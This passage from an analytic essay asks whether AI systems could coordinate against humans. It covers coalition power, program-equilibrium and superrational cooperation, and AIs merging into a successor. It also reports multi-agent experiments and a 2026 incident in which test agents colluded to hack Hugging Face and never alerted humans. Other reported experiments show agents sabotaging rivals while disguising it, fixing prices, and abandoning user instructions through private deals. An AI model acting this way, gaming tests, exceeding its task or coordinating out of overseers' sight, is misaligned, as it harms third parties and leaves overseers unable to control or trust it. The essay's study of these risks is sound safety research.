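A weak party's influence can therefore be large, but a small shift in power can remove it. If the stronger AI in the first case grew from 49 to 51 at the other's expense, humans' share of influence would fall from one third to zero, even though they had lost no power. Mergers could help or hurt humans. If the four AIs at 24 formed two pairs that each acted as one, humans' share would rise from one fifth to one third. If three of the four merged, it would fall to zero.

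The results also depend on how much power a coalition needs to win. If defence is easier than attack, a bare majority may not be enough. If a coalition needs two thirds of all power, humans have no influence in any of the four cases. If it needs three quarters, humans regain one fifth of the influence in the case with four AIs, because three AIs together have only 72 and need either the fourth AI or humans. Nobody could know the threshold in advance as precisely as council members know their voting rules.

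In a real conflict, a coalition with 52% of the power against 48% would have closer to even odds than the certain victory the example assumes. Two AIs with 97% against humans with 3% would almost surely win, so an AI that disliked risk would prefer to side with the other AI. The example also assumes that allies' power adds up and that all humans act together. If governments and companies backed different AIs, humanity's 3% would be split, and each part might be too small to matter.

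The Shapley value also treats every order of arrival as equally likely. If the two AIs in the first case always approached each other before they approached humans, humans would always arrive last, and their influence would fall from one third to zero. If one AI were partly aligned and always joined immediately before or after humans, that AI and humans would each have half the influence, and the other AI would have none.

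## Whether AIs could make agreements that leave humans out

Two AIs might both gain from removing humans and still fail to do it, because each would have to rely on the other. Suppose they agree to disable human control together and share the gains. Each can keep the agreement or betray its partner, for instance by reporting the plot for a reward or by seizing everything once the humans are gone. Each cell of the table lists the first AI's payoff, then the second's.

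| | Second AI keeps the agreement | Second AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| First AI keeps the agreement | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First AI betrays | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second AI keeps the agreement, the first gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If the second breaks it, the first gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Each AI does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so two AIs that reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

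The more AIs join a conspiracy, the more likely it is that one of them will inform on the others. If each of twenty conspirators had an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that none of them did would be about 36%. An AI that expected another to inform would want to inform first, since humans would probably delete the AIs that had kept quiet.

People overcome such dilemmas with contracts that courts enforce, or by dealing with each other repeatedly. AIs plotting against humans could not sue each other, and an AI betrayed after a takeover might not survive to retaliate. Theorists have proposed several other ways for AIs to trust each other.

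### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before they act. The simplest program that can cooperate safely does so if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays it. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the remaining copy would betray it. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

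This kind of cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies of a program will betray each other if a comment is added to one copy's code, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. AIs from different companies would never be able to cooperate this way. A program could instead run the other program to see what it will do, but if both do this, each waits forever for the other's answer.

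In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it betrays the other program. As long as the mathematics is sound, no program can trick FairBot into cooperating and then betray it.

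When FairBot meets another FairBot, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. It seems that they could equally well both cooperate or both betray. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever a proof of P exists. The formal system in which it searches can therefore prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true".
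3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this sentence about any statement also proves the statement itself.
4. So a proof of P exists. FairBot finds it and cooperates.

The same reasoning does not make them betray each other, because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation and betrays when it finds none.

Two FairBots can cooperate without being copies, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". A proof of A makes the second program cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate. A proof of "A and B" would make both statements true, so by Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, and both programs cooperate.

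Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but two copies of a FairBot with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by computer.

Humans would do badly against such programs. Nobody can read a person's code, so FairBot would find no proof that a person will cooperate and would betray even the most trustworthy one. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which, before it cooperates, also requires a proof that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it betrays anyone who cooperates unconditionally, so it would betray humans who promised to treat AIs well whatever the AIs did.

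Today's AIs are far from being able to do this. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no one can prove much about how it will behave from reading them. An AI would also need to know that its partner was running the code it had inspected, since the partner could show it one program and run another.

### Minds that expect to choose alike

Another proposal doesn't involve code. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. He reasoned that because they are alike and face the same choice, they will make the same decision, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality.

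The players do not have to be identical. Suppose an AI treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's and thinks there is a probability q that the two will match. Under the payoffs in the table, its expected payoff is 2q for keeping the agreement and 3 − 2q for betraying it, so keeping it is better if q is above 75%. Copies of one model facing the same situation might easily pass that threshold. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes on test questions, but this is weak evidence that they would make the same choice when each could gain by betraying the other.

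Many decision theorists reject this approach. They would still advise an AI to betray its partner, because by the time the AI chooses, the partner's decision does not depend on what it does. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, to say the least, that having similar minds is enough reason to cooperate.

Thane Ruthenis applies the idea to superintelligent AIs in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. AIs can reason badly in many different ways, but they all reason about the same reality, so they should become more alike as their reasoning improves. They could then predict one another well enough to conspire without communicating. An AI might consider pretending to cooperate and then betraying the others at the end, but the others would think of it too, and all of them would lose the gains from cooperation.

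Humans would be left out of the agreement because they and the AIs could not predict each other. Ruthenis compares humans to one of three suspects whom the police question separately, when the other two are old friends. Each friend guesses which alibi the other will give, so their stories match and the third suspect's stands out, although nobody meant to incriminate him.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that AIs that reason alike will also choose alike. Two excellent reasoners with different goals can agree about every fact and still act differently. For example, an AI that needs only a little computing power has less to gain from a conspiracy than one that wants all of it, and might reasonably report the conspiracy.

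### Building one successor

AIs could also merge instead of making agreements as separate parties. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two companies. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with each hiding information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the larger company has more trouble getting its managers and staff to serve the owners' interests. Two AIs might avoid that trouble by building a third AI that pursues a combination of their goals. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that this could let AIs coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale.

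Two AIs can't always reach a compromise by adding their goals together. Suppose one wants computer chips for proving theorems, the other wants them for simulating the weather, and they agree that their successor will give theorems a weight of 0.6 and weather 0.4. If each goal's value rises in direct proportion to its chips, the successor will use every chip on theorems, because a chip adds 0.6 there and only 0.4 on the weather. The weather AI would never accept this. If each goal's value instead rises with the logarithm of its chips, so that each extra chip adds less than the one before, the successor will divide the chips 60 to 40. The AIs could also write a fixed division into the successor's goals.

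They would still have to trust each other while building it. They could work in a data centre that both could inspect and hand over their resources in small steps. If each transferred 1% at a time, a cheat could gain only about 1% before the other stopped.

A bigger obstacle is that an AI might not know how to give a successor its own goals. Current training produces AIs whose goals nobody can read off or write down, so a misaligned AI would face its own version of the alignment problem. Ruthenis expects superintelligent AIs to solve it. Humans in this scenario have not solved it, so they could not tell whether the proposed successor would respect their interests. An AI could offer them the solution, but they could not verify that it was real.

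Merging could also put the AIs that are safest for people at a disadvantage. If humans can shut an AI down or change its goals, that AI cannot promise that humans would be unable to do the same to a joint successor. Other AIs might refuse to merge with it unless it first escaped human control.

Better tools for trust would also help AIs that care about people, though. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If AIs could use them to prove facts about their goals, those that cared about people could find one another and combine. Since they would already want similar things, they would have less to bargain over than AIs with unrelated goals.

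AIs of comparable power may not need any of these techniques. If each kept its own data centres and weapons after a takeover, each could punish a partner that broke the agreement. A lasting balance of power among AIs could therefore hold a conspiracy together as well as stop one AI from dominating the others.

### The side that negotiates faster

Ruthenis finds the arguments about code and similar minds plausible but thinks AIs could exclude humans without either, just by negotiating with each other faster and in more detail than with humans. Each extra round of talks gives them another chance to shape the deal in their own favour.

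In Ruthenis's story, two rival industrial nations want the resources on a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it. But the two nations' envoys meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. One side hints at the offer to win a point in another negotiation, which makes its rival suspicious and the trap less likely to work. After a few more meetings, both sides know what the tribe is planning. The rival then makes a better offer, perhaps including concessions on a trade treaty the tribe has never heard of, and the two nations divide the land.

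AIs would not need superhuman ability to make agreements that leave humans out. Two AIs of ordinary ability that exchanged a proposal every ten seconds could get through about 60,000 between weekly meetings of a human committee. Superintelligent AIs would negotiate even faster and make better proposals. The ability to merge or to predict one another's thoughts might come much later, if at all, and would probably develop gradually.

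But speed helps AIs reach an agreement more than it helps them keep one. Two AIs that settle every detail within a minute can still betray each other soon after. Ruthenis's envoys represent nations that will have to deal with each other for decades, which gives them a reason to keep their word. AIs that expected to be replaced by newer models within months would have less reason to do so, unless the takeover itself would prevent their replacement.

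It is also unclear how much slow communication contributed to the exclusion of groups from past agreements. European powers and the United States agreed on rules for claiming African territory at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, and no African state took part. The powers did not invite any, and faster negotiation by Africans would not have changed that. The Haudenosaunee dealt constantly and skilfully with both Britain and France, but lost much of their bargaining power when France left. In both cases, weakness seems to explain the outcome better than slow communication does. If the same is true of humans and AIs, humans who could communicate fast enough to join the negotiations would still have little to offer.

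In the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a forum post that shares a critic's response to the *AI 2027* forecast, readers argued over whether humans or AIs could make more credible promises. One side held that humans have an advantage because they can use contracts and courts, which they already intend to uphold. An AI that plans to break the law and lie to its owners gives its fellow conspirators little reason to believe it, and revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason. Humans and AIs can also talk in plain language, so the AIs do not necessarily start with an advantage in communication.

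The other side replied that the AIs would arrange for each of them to have some bargaining power after a takeover, so none would have to rely on promises. It also doubted that humans would make good offers even if they could. A few people could promise an AI money, but only a government could give it legal rights that would be hard to take away.

### AI advisers for humans

Humans might take part in agreements among AIs by sending AIs to negotiate for them. An AI representative could answer proposals in seconds, follow side deals between other AIs, and perhaps inspect those AIs' code. It would have to represent its clients honestly and stay within their instructions, but it would not need to share all of humanity's values.

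An AI adviser that humans could trust would still be hard to get. Ruthenis argues that if humans could verify what an AI wants, they would build an aligned one and wouldn't need to play AIs off against each other. This overstates the problem, since people may be able to trust an AI with a narrow job before they can trust one to run the world. But the adviser would be useful only if it was about as capable as the AIs negotiating with humans, and an adviser built on the same model as one of those AIs might share that AI's hidden goals.

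Even with a loyal adviser, people would have to trade speed against control. If they must approve each proposal, the adviser can only negotiate at human speed. If they let it make binding promises alone, it may commit them to something they would have refused. They could set limits in advance, such as never giving up control of the food supply, and let the adviser bargain freely within them. The other AIs would then have to believe that humans would honour the result, which they might doubt because an elected government can reverse what the last one agreed.

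### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks people can organise AIs in ways that prevent collusion. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets out conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds one about communication.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| It needs only a few AIs | It needs many AIs |
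| It can succeed without everyone | One defector can ruin it |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | The AIs have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information passes through a few limited channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

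Drexler's example is a group of AIs that answer difficult questions, including some about AI safety. Some of the AIs propose answers and others look for faults in them. He thinks developers would choose the conditions in the right-hand column for ordinary reasons. Competing proposals improve the answers, critics catch mistakes, and an AI that gets only the information it needs for its task is easier to manage. He says the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

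The number of critics matters a great deal if they work independently. If each has a 30% chance of exposing a deceptive answer, the answer gets past ten independent critics less than 3% of the time. If the ten share so many blind spots that they are only as effective as two independent critics, which is roughly true of panels of language models, the answer gets past them 49% of the time. Drexler's argument therefore requires AIs that differ from one another more than the leading models do now.

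More AIs do not always make a conspiracy harder. A commenter on the forum version of Drexler's argument observed that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large one can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that potential defectors still make large human conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because some plots need everyone to cooperate and others need only enough people. A deceptive answer fails if one critic exposes it, but a coalition of AIs with most of the world's power can still succeed if a few members defect.

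Drexler also argues that an AI with a bounded task has little occasion to conspire. He recommends using fixed models that do not remember earlier tasks, so that each decision stands alone. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay describes how this might work for a superintelligent AI. It plans the next five minutes of care for a patient in intensive care, and milliseconds later it checks whether a building is stable, with no memory of the patient. It does not know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching, so it could hardly negotiate an agreement with other AIs.

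In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler adds that people's intuitions about intelligence were shaped by evolved creatures, the only intelligences they knew before AI. Evolution favours creatures that try to survive, but developers select AIs for how well they do tasks, so a capable AI need not be ambitious.

Developers have moved some way from this design. They offer a few general models for almost every purpose, and people use them as agents that work for hours, keep notes and send messages to other agents. Drexler's approach might still suit an organisation that wants reliable advice and can choose how to get it. It offers much less protection in a world of competing companies and governments, where nobody can stop other people's AIs from keeping records of earlier work or communicating with each other.

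### The exchange between Drexler and Yudkowsky

When Drexler posted his argument on a forum in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with what he called the standard objection. He argued that if twenty entities much smarter than humans can all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to think that humans can prevent it. Each might simulate a range of minds like the others and cooperate if enough of those minds would cooperate too. Yudkowsky thinks humans could not join such an agreement because they cannot model the AIs well enough. If humans could, he argued, they would not need to set AIs against each other, because they could make a deal with one of them.

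Drexler had considered a similar scenario in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs could infer one another's existence and use a decision theory that favours collusion. But he argues that AIs that clever would also infer that some of the others differed from them and worked as critics and judges, so they would see that an attempt to collude was likely to fail.

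Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who had to prove what. Drexler's collected posts, *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, include much of the exchange. Drexler argued that because researchers had used the fear of collusion to dismiss promising approaches, they owed "something like a theorem". He quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion made many assumptions that nobody had stated. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector, but doubted that current training methods would produce such a set, or that the defection would help humans.

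Another reader, Adam Jermyn, thought Drexler's standard was unhelpful because people deciding which approaches to pursue need to know how likely collusion is, even if no one can show that it is inevitable. He thought collusion between copies of one model was fairly likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler answered that developers should treat copies as a single source of information and give important checks to different systems. Developers could also deny copies a shared clock, which would make it harder for the copies to act at the same moment.

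Yudkowsky then conceded that he could believe relatively weak AIs, trained by current methods, might fail to cooperate with each other. But he asked how people would use these weak AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler called this the key question. He replied that the systems Yudkowsky considered weak could still be excellent at limited tasks such as engineering design, planning and simulated attacks. In his view, people could use them to build strong defences before any hostile AI was ready, with far more resources than an attacker would have. A stronger AI's plans would then have limited effect. Drexler does not think his checks require weak AIs, because he means his argument about collusion to cover superintelligent systems too.

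Yudkowsky preferred building one AI that thinks only about nanotechnology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. He gave this plan poor odds too, but thought it safer than having AIs watch one another for deceit, because those AIs have to become good at thinking about deception. This is a real drawback of using AIs as checks, but it is a weaker objection if developers already build general AIs that understand people and deception well.

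Drexler's plan depends heavily on having enough time. As with the Covid vaccines, making and distributing the defences would take much longer than designing them. Software fixes might reach most important computers within six months, but protecting power grids, or protecting every city against engineered diseases, would probably take years. The plan also needs a rule about what to defend against. *Drexler on AI Risk* argues that aggression may be hard to define, especially when an AI aims at something less than world domination, and that a successful system of deterrence might leave a small technological elite in charge.

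Drexler and Yudkowsky would interpret the same experiment differently. If today's AIs regularly exposed one another's plots, Drexler could take it as support, but Yudkowsky has already granted that weak AIs may behave this way. If two copies of a model colluded through an open channel, Yudkowsky's worry would look more serious, but Drexler already expects collusion under those conditions. To count against Drexler, the colluding AIs would need to have different training, opposed roles and only narrow channels between them, and any of them could have gained by exposing the others. Yudkowsky's view would be weakened if a group of AIs, each much more capable than the people in charge of them, kept checking one another when they could all have done better by conspiring.

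Researchers could look for a trend before such AIs exist. They could keep the roles, rewards and channels of communication the same and replace the AIs with more capable ones each year. If collusion became more common, that would suggest that Drexler's conditions become less effective as AIs get better at predicting one another. If collusion stayed rare over several generations, researchers would have more reason to rely on those conditions for the next generation, though a group of AIs that had learned to hide its collusion would produce the same result.

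## What groups of AI agents have done in experiments and incidents

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents, nearly all of them copies of one OpenAI model, found a way to message each other and used it to attack another company. The incident shows how readily current AIs collude, but it does not refute Drexler, who already expects copies to collude when they can communicate freely. Researchers have also put smaller groups of agents in situations where they could oppose, ignore or join in what the others were doing.

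In most of these groups, all the agents ran on the same model. They had little at stake, and their goals lasted only as long as the task. The results are therefore weak evidence about how rival superhuman AIs would behave and better evidence about how today's agents behave by default. That default behavior matters because the first AIs able to try to become dominant will probably be trained in similar ways.

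### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records.

OpenAI launched a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to work in isolation. Each had to break into a program using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model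 that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the attackers wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They already had a way to work out the answers, but they believed a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Hundreds of agents shared this false belief, which helped turn a search for a way to cheat into an attack on a company.

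Once one agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation quickly rose from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90%. Some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments whose results would help the others. Coordinators looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". METR did not notice any agents free-riding on the others' work.

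This case counts against the hope that AIs will check one another. The free-rider problem makes resistance harder and should make conspiracies harder too, but it did not stop these agents from conspiring. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain their behaviour.

### One refusal and no reports

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR describes one that recognised the others' activity as malicious and stayed out of it entirely. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. *Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Chassang (2026), quotes OpenAI's account, in which an agent calls the break-in "clearly unethical" and declines to join. This may be the same agent that METR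 describes.

In one case an agent did restrain another. The first agent asked the message board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent vetoed the plan because it considered the email a form of manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. So the agents could enforce a norm among themselves on a matter as small as an email, but many of them were breaking into a company's servers at the time.

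No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 records and found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one, though the agents had found ways onto the internet. A few treated the other agents as the proper authority and raised their concerns on the message board instead.

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none of them did would be less than one in a thousand. Either the true chance was far below 1%, or the agents were too alike to treat as independent. Both possibilities weaken the case for expecting a large conspiracy of AIs to leak.

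However, the agents had little reason to inform on one another. Nobody had assigned any of them to watch the others or offered a reward like the one Brin proposes. They were not rivals either, since one agent could pass the test without making another fail. The incident shows what happens without these safeguards, but not how well they would work.

The agents also seem to have influenced each other. One admitted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* highlights this remark and notes that the agents had begun calling themselves a swarm. Vaid found the same kind of influence in experiments on cheating. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) lists the spread of unsafe behaviour between agents among the failures seen when twenty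 researchers spent two weeks probing agents with email accounts and lasting memories.

The agents did not always trust each other. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent seems to have accepted a signature without checking it. Signing messages is far simpler than proving things about another AI's code, but the agents adopted it within days and without human help.

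The attack faded when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. There is no sign that opposition from other agents helped end the attack.

The records were too long for people to read in full, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. METR found that it made errors and adopted the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that it had lied. Some refusals or attempts to report may therefore be missing from the count. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been lenient towards similar models, a bias that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges.

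### Problems that no agent treats as its own

An agent that doesn't join in misbehavior can still fail to stop it by leaving the problem to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who do nothing in an emergency because other people are present.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, a team had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. The researchers compared the teams with a single agent doing the whole job, and ran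 each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. How a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

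The teams tested the finished sepsis software on real data less often than the single agent did, so they were less likely to find out that it was missing patients. When an agent on a team did notice, it was more likely to explain the problem away or treat it as a colleague's responsibility. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

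Several obvious remedies were unreliable. On the sepsis task, having the agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most helpful remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In a separate test, agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. An independent ethics lead made teams running on Opus 4.1 behave better than a single agent.

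A company can easily appoint a safety lead for its own agents. Rival AIs have no shared manager to appoint one, and a lead that could overrule all of them would itself be dominant. The failed remedies are closer to a balance of power than a safety lead is, because all the agents watch each other and none is in charge. But these agents shared a goal and had nothing to lose from a colleague's mistake. An AI that would lose its own computers if a rival won would have a stronger reason to watch for problems.

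### One agent for each person

People with different interests usually want their own agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all users with groups in which each user had their own agent. It tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios where users competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget or a place in a doctor's calendar. The separate agents did worse for the group than the single agent in all four settings.

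In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight, and the budget was too small to run every job. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. A smaller share of the agents acted in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted at least once in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. Adding an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own improved the results at every group size.

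If opposition to a bid for dominance followed the same pattern, twenty AIs could put up less resistance than four. But participation probably fell for several reasons, and these agents were only dividing up a budget; no one had done anything wrong.

Models also differed widely in how they treated other agents' work. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two nights, and Opus 5 never did. The groups in which this happened usually got more valuable work done, so judging agents by their group's total output would favour those that interfered with others' jobs.

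In another setting, a group of users placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one of them made a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In 65–77% of the groups of agents, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. Often the agent that placed the order had not yet read the message containing the request. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 groups that had previously failed honoured the request, compared with 46% when they retried without the block.

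Agents sometimes failed people even when at least one agent had the necessary information. In a simulated clinic with no free appointments, agents had to find room for urgent patients by moving routine ones. When the facts about a patient arrived in several calls, Opus 5 agents failed some patients, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95% when agents had a firm rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, along with instructions to act on what other callers said and to book before ending the call. Current agents can therefore look after people much better when someone tells them exactly what to do, but the resistance premise requires them to act against a threat that nobody foresaw.

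### When agents fight and when they collude

Agents do oppose one another when they cannot all succeed. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

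All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised their own sabotage as routine maintenance or another agent's work. Even identical copies fought, which supports the view that AIs with conflicting goals will obstruct one another even if they are very similar.

How the fight ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first won by force and then given up its advantage. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest over whose version of the program ran fastest,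 and the losers gave up. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had privately looked for a contest that would seem neutral but that it would probably win.

For ordinary software work, a truce is better than sabotage, but it is less reassuring if people are relying on rival agents to keep each other in check. When the agents settled their conflict with a contest, two of the three abandoned their users' instructions because of a deal that no user had approved. If the three users had been governments counting on their AIs to hold the others back, all three would have lost control of the outcome, and two would also have lost the contest.

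Agents behaved very differently when Anthropic had groups of three to eight of them compete as sellers in a simple market. They all bought a product at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until the price falls almost to cost, because the cheapest seller gets all the customers. When the agents could talk in private, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents watched the public price list and matched one another to the penny. The published description is short and does not give the size of the price increase, so it is unclear how much the collusion would cost customers.

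Yudkowsky's distinction between opposed and merely different goals helps explain the contrast. The program could be in only one language, so one agent's success meant failure for the other two. The sellers, however, could all earn more by charging their customers more. The customers had no part in the talks, and humans would be in the same position if AIs divided up the world. On this evidence, telling each AI to pursue its own interests does not stop AIs from colluding when they can all gain at the expense of outsiders.

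Similar agents did not always cooperate, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all betrayed one another at the same time. Rapoport would have expected them to choose alike, but their choice left them all worse off than cooperating would have. A conspiracy among copies of an AI agent might collapse in the same way.

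### Noticing a lie and being believed

Even AIs with every reason to resist a bid for dominance would first have to recognise it. Anthropic tested this skill by giving an agent a series of decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four sources. One source sometimes lied, and the agent could detect the lies only by noticing that they contradicted the other sources' reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

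An agent that spots the danger must then convince the others. In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew a fact the others didn't, and the group would choose the better option if it shared and weighed these private facts. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. The agents either kept their private facts to themselves or gave way once the group seemed to agree.

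A bid for dominance might look much like this, with each AI holding one odd detail while the shared evidence suggests that nothing is wrong. Most of the models in the test would have missed it. Mythos 5 did much better, which is encouraging, but it was also the best at reaching truces with its rivals. A better understanding of other agents may help AIs form conspiracies as well as expose them.

### Whether rule-enforcing agents can hold out

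Chassang studies whether AIs that care about people and refuse to deal with those that don't would survive in competition with selfish ones. In his simulation, 100 farms grow either barley or hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to spend on expansion. Every round 40 farms die, and the farms that spent the most on expansion are the most likely to fill the empty places with copies of their own rules, so generosity to humans is a handicap.

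OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made all the decisions. Each farm followed a short list of written principles, which its trading partners could read and which the model revised after every round. Chassang tried four sets of starting principles, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each:

- Altruists give at least half their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- Enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that will not commit to giving at least 40%.
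- Norm enforcers also refuse to trade with farms that are not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic enforcers relax their demands when the average farm gives little, and give less themselves when a partner does not share.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Trades that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
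| Norm enforcers | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms helped, but giving declined in every version. By the last twenty rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three sets of principles gave only about 6%. The decline was usually gradual. As the model revised the principles, notes about which seeds grew best and how to expand crowded out the commitment to humans. The norm enforcers gave away a larger share than the ordinary enforcers but hardly more beer, because they had refused so many trades that there was less to give.

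Chassang's mathematical model explains why enforcement can collapse. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, so selfish farms can trade only with each other too. If a fraction u of all farms is selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability u and spends all its beer on growth. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and spends half. Enforcers grow faster only if

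½ × (1 − u) > u,

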